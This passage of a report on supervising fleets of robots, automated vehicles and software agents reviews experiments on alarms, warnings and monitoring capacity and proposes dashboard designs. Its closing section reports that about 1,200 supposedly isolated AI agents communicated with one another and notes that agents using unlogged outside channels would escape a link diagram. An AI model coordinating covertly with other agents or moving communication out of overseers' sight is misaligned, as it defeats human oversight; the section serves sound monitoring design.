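Warnings helped most when participants supervised six robots. The median number of complete stops was zero with warnings and two without them (p = 0.016), and participants corrected straying robots about two seconds sooner with warnings. With three robots, corrections came about one second sooner, and there was no significant difference in the number of stops. Participants earned points for keeping robots on their paths, and warnings raised the six-robot score by about 170 points out of a possible 9,000. The benefit was consistent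 but small, partly because participants still earned half the points for a straying robot.

Participants rated their mental load higher with six robots than with three. With warnings on, they rated it lower and found it less exhausting to locate important information. They also judged the robots more capable when there were six. One robot strayed every five seconds in every condition, so each robot in a group of six strayed half as often as each robot in a group of three, which may have made the six look more reliable.

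The warnings appear to have drawn attention away from the map. More than half the participants said that, with warnings on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back rather than to monitor them. One reported losing sight of the other robots while dealing with a warning. Six still preferred to rely on the map. Bahodi and colleagues had no eye tracker, so the evidence about where people looked comes from interviews.

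The experiment could not measure the harm from this loss of overview. The icons apparently followed the simulator's record of each robot's state, so participants could ignore the map at little risk. A real detector misses some faults, and an operator who assumes that no warning means no fault might not see them. To measure that risk, researchers could let some robots stray without a warning and compare how often people notice them with warnings on and off for the other robots.

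### All the alarms or one at a time

When several robots need help, the software can show the operator every alarm or only the one to handle next. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues compared these approaches in a simulated search for disaster victims. The participants, who had no experience controlling robots, mainly looked for victims through the robots' cameras but also had to free robots that got stuck.

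In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots for 15 minutes with each of three displays. One had no alarms, one listed every failed robot, and one showed a single alarm at a time in order of arrival. The total delay before participants selected failed robots was 1,210 seconds without alarms, 933 with the full list and 1,120 with single alarms. Only the difference between the full list and no alarms was clearly significant. With the full list, participants also responded sooner when a victim came into view, although the software gave no alarms for victims. Spending less time looking for stuck robots may have left them more time for the cameras. But they did not find more victims or search a larger area.

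The second experiment had another 30 participants, eight robots and failures that took different times to repair. Serving the shortest job first is the mathematically optimal way to complete as many jobs as possible, so Lewis and colleagues added a display that chose alarms by that rule:

| Average per session | All alarms | Shortest repair first | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
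| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False or duplicate victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The full list helped people repair robots, but people using it missed more victims and reported more frustration. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing which robot to help took attention from the search. The robots also travelled slightly farther with the full list, though not significantly, and may have passed more victims. The number of victims found did not differ significantly between the displays.

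The shortest-first rule did not produce the advantage that the mathematics predicts. The prediction assumes that an operator can switch jobs without losing time or effort, but a person has to work out each robot's position and problem again. In a later analysis, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues argue that good guidance can fail because its form makes it hard for people to follow.

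A full list that is sorted by priority and leaves the choice to the operator might keep the advantages of both displays, but these experiments did not test one.

### Watching automated vehicles remotely

Companies that run driverless buses or taxis may employ remote operators who watch several vehicles and call for a driver when a vehicle gets stuck. *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles* (Shoffner and Feng, 2024) found that people detected failures about as accurately with two simulated vehicles as with one, but their workload was higher.

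*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports a Coventry University experiment with larger fleets. In it, 24 people monitored three, five, seven or nine simulated vehicles and decided which ones needed a driver. They did not drive the vehicles themselves, so the experiment tested the limits on monitoring separately from the time an intervention takes. Situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With only three, participants tended to call for help unnecessarily.

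The paper's abstract describes temporary surges to nine vehicles, the largest fleet, as manageable without a significant drop in performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Both accounts support five as a reasonable number in this simulation. The average response took 13 seconds, which may be acceptable for a bus waiting at a junction but not for a vehicle about to crash.

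Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, used the same experiment to examine an alert. Each vehicle's video had a coloured border, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, and a message giving the reason. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds at a standstill, but in the last event of each trial, one vehicle stopped for much longer and its border did not change. Participants intervened more often, both when help was needed (p = 0.004) and when it was not (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

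The colour code may explain the effect. Participants had learned that green meant "not stopped" and amber meant "stopped, but probably only temporarily", so an amber border was partly reassuring. A border that stayed green on a stationary vehicle contradicted the video and the timer, and that mismatch could itself look like a fault. The altered event also always came last in a trial, so its position may account for part of the effect.

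Participants intervened more often when vehicles stopped for longer (r = 0.83), whether or not intervention was needed. More than half of all unnecessary interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants could not see how boarding was going, and some asked for a camera inside the vehicle or more messages. A timer that also showed the expected duration, such as "boarding: 40 s, usually under 60 s", might prevent some of these interventions.

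The operator's controls affect capacity too. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people handled up to four simultaneous requests from automated vehicles at road works, using three ways of giving instructions. Participants resolved the fewest requests when they had to guide a vehicle's trajectory, and they preferred planning a path for it.

### Designing a fleet view

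A fleet view should start by showing every agent on one screen, since scrolling reduced the number of robots people could keep active. Each agent can have a small tile in a fixed position, or a symbol on a map if location matters. Five participants at Aalborg suggested putting warnings on the map so they wouldn't have to look back and forth between the map and the list. Warnings on the map would also keep the other robots in view while the operator deals with one.

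The tiles need to distinguish several states that can look alike:

| State | Meaning | Useful detail |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Making progress at the expected rate | Current task and latest progress |
| Idle | Has no task | Time since the last task ended |
| Waiting | Needs an answer or approval | The question and how long it has waited |
| Stalled | Has a task but is making no progress | Time since the last progress |
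| Out of contact | Sends no telemetry | Age of the last message |

A moving robot or a busy program is not necessarily making progress. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that quickly gets closer to its target while heading into a dead end. A software agent can run the same failing command a hundred times. The "stalled" label should therefore depend on completed steps, such as areas searched or tests passed, rather than on movement or message counts. The detector will still sometimes apply the label wrongly, for example during a long calculation.

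An agent can also be working with reduced capability. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture in which a vehicle that encounters an unfamiliar object switches from AI-based perception to a simpler backup. The vehicle alerts the remote centre only if it can't resolve the problem itself. This saves the operator's time, but the vehicle's tile on the dashboard should still show that it is using the backup.

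Next to the overview, a list can rank the agents that need attention. The ranking should combine how long each problem takes to fix with how soon it will cause harm. Suppose that three requests arrive within seconds of each other:

| Order of arrival | Request | Time to resolve | Time left before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct a report's data source | 5 min | 2 hours |
| 2 | Redirect a drone with a low battery | 3 min | 4 min |
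| 3 | Approve a file transfer | 20 s | 1 hour |

An operator who handled the jobs in order of arrival would reach the drone too late. Taking the shortest job first, the operator would approve the transfer and redirect the drone after 3 minutes 20 seconds, just in time. If the drone had only three minutes left, the operator would have to handle it first. The list should also keep its order while the operator is selecting a row, because a new alert could otherwise move the wrong agent under the cursor.

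The last part of the design helps the operator return to an agent after an interruption. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing a robot, recalling its situation, solving the problem and giving the command. A short summary can speed up recall by showing the agent's goal, its last completed step, the reason for the alert and what has changed since the operator last looked. If recall takes 30 seconds of a one-minute intervention and the summary cuts it to 10 seconds, the fan-out estimate rises from 10 to 14.5. The overview should also keep an unfinished intervention marked, so that the operator does not forget it after attending to a more urgent one.

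Grouping the tiles by mission would suit the shift from vehicles to missions that Cook and Smallman described. The operator could then see that two stalled drones are delaying the same search and that a third has a replacement nearby.

### Consoles for software agents

Makers of software agents now offer similar overviews. AWS's *Mission Control*, the documentation for a console in the Amazon Quick desktop application, describes a single list of what every agent has done. Users can filter the list by agent or show only the agents that need input. They can watch a current run, pause or cancel it, and approve or refuse an agent's request to access another company's application. For a finished run, they can read a summary, open the files it produced and review the events of its subtasks. A pop-up window shows runs, requests for input and schedules without opening the full console.

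The console also displays four totals: runs that ended in an error, agents now running, tasks completed in the past week, and all runs. A stalled agent counts as running, so these totals don't distinguish it from a healthy one. They also don't show whether a run that finished without an error gave a wrong answer, as happened with the sales report in the previous section. The documentation nevertheless presents the totals and the run history as reasons to be confident that the agents are working correctly.

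AWS describes the console as suitable for 2 to 20 agents, but the documentation reports no test with operators. As a rough estimate from the earlier arithmetic, each of 20 agents can ask for help only about once an hour if each intervention takes two minutes and the operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time. That leaves no time for reviewing finished work. Researchers could usefully test this by giving operators a fleet with stalled agents and plausible wrong results, then counting how many of these problems they find as the fleet grows.

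### Showing links between agents

A list of separate agents can also fail to show what they do together. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026). This is a reason for dashboards to show the links between agents as well as each agent's state.

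Such a view could draw a line whenever one agent reads a message or file another has written, and highlight any line the system's rules do not allow. If 12 agents with separate tasks each opened the same shared file, one file access would hardly stand out in each agent's trace, but the diagram would show 12 lines meeting at the file. With hundreds of agents, the software would have to group the permitted links and show the unexpected ones individually to keep the diagram readable.

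The diagram can show only the channels that the system records. Agents that exchange information through an outside website will appear unconnected if the system logs only their direct messages. The diagram should list the channels it covers so that an operator does not take a missing line as proof that two agents are not communicating.
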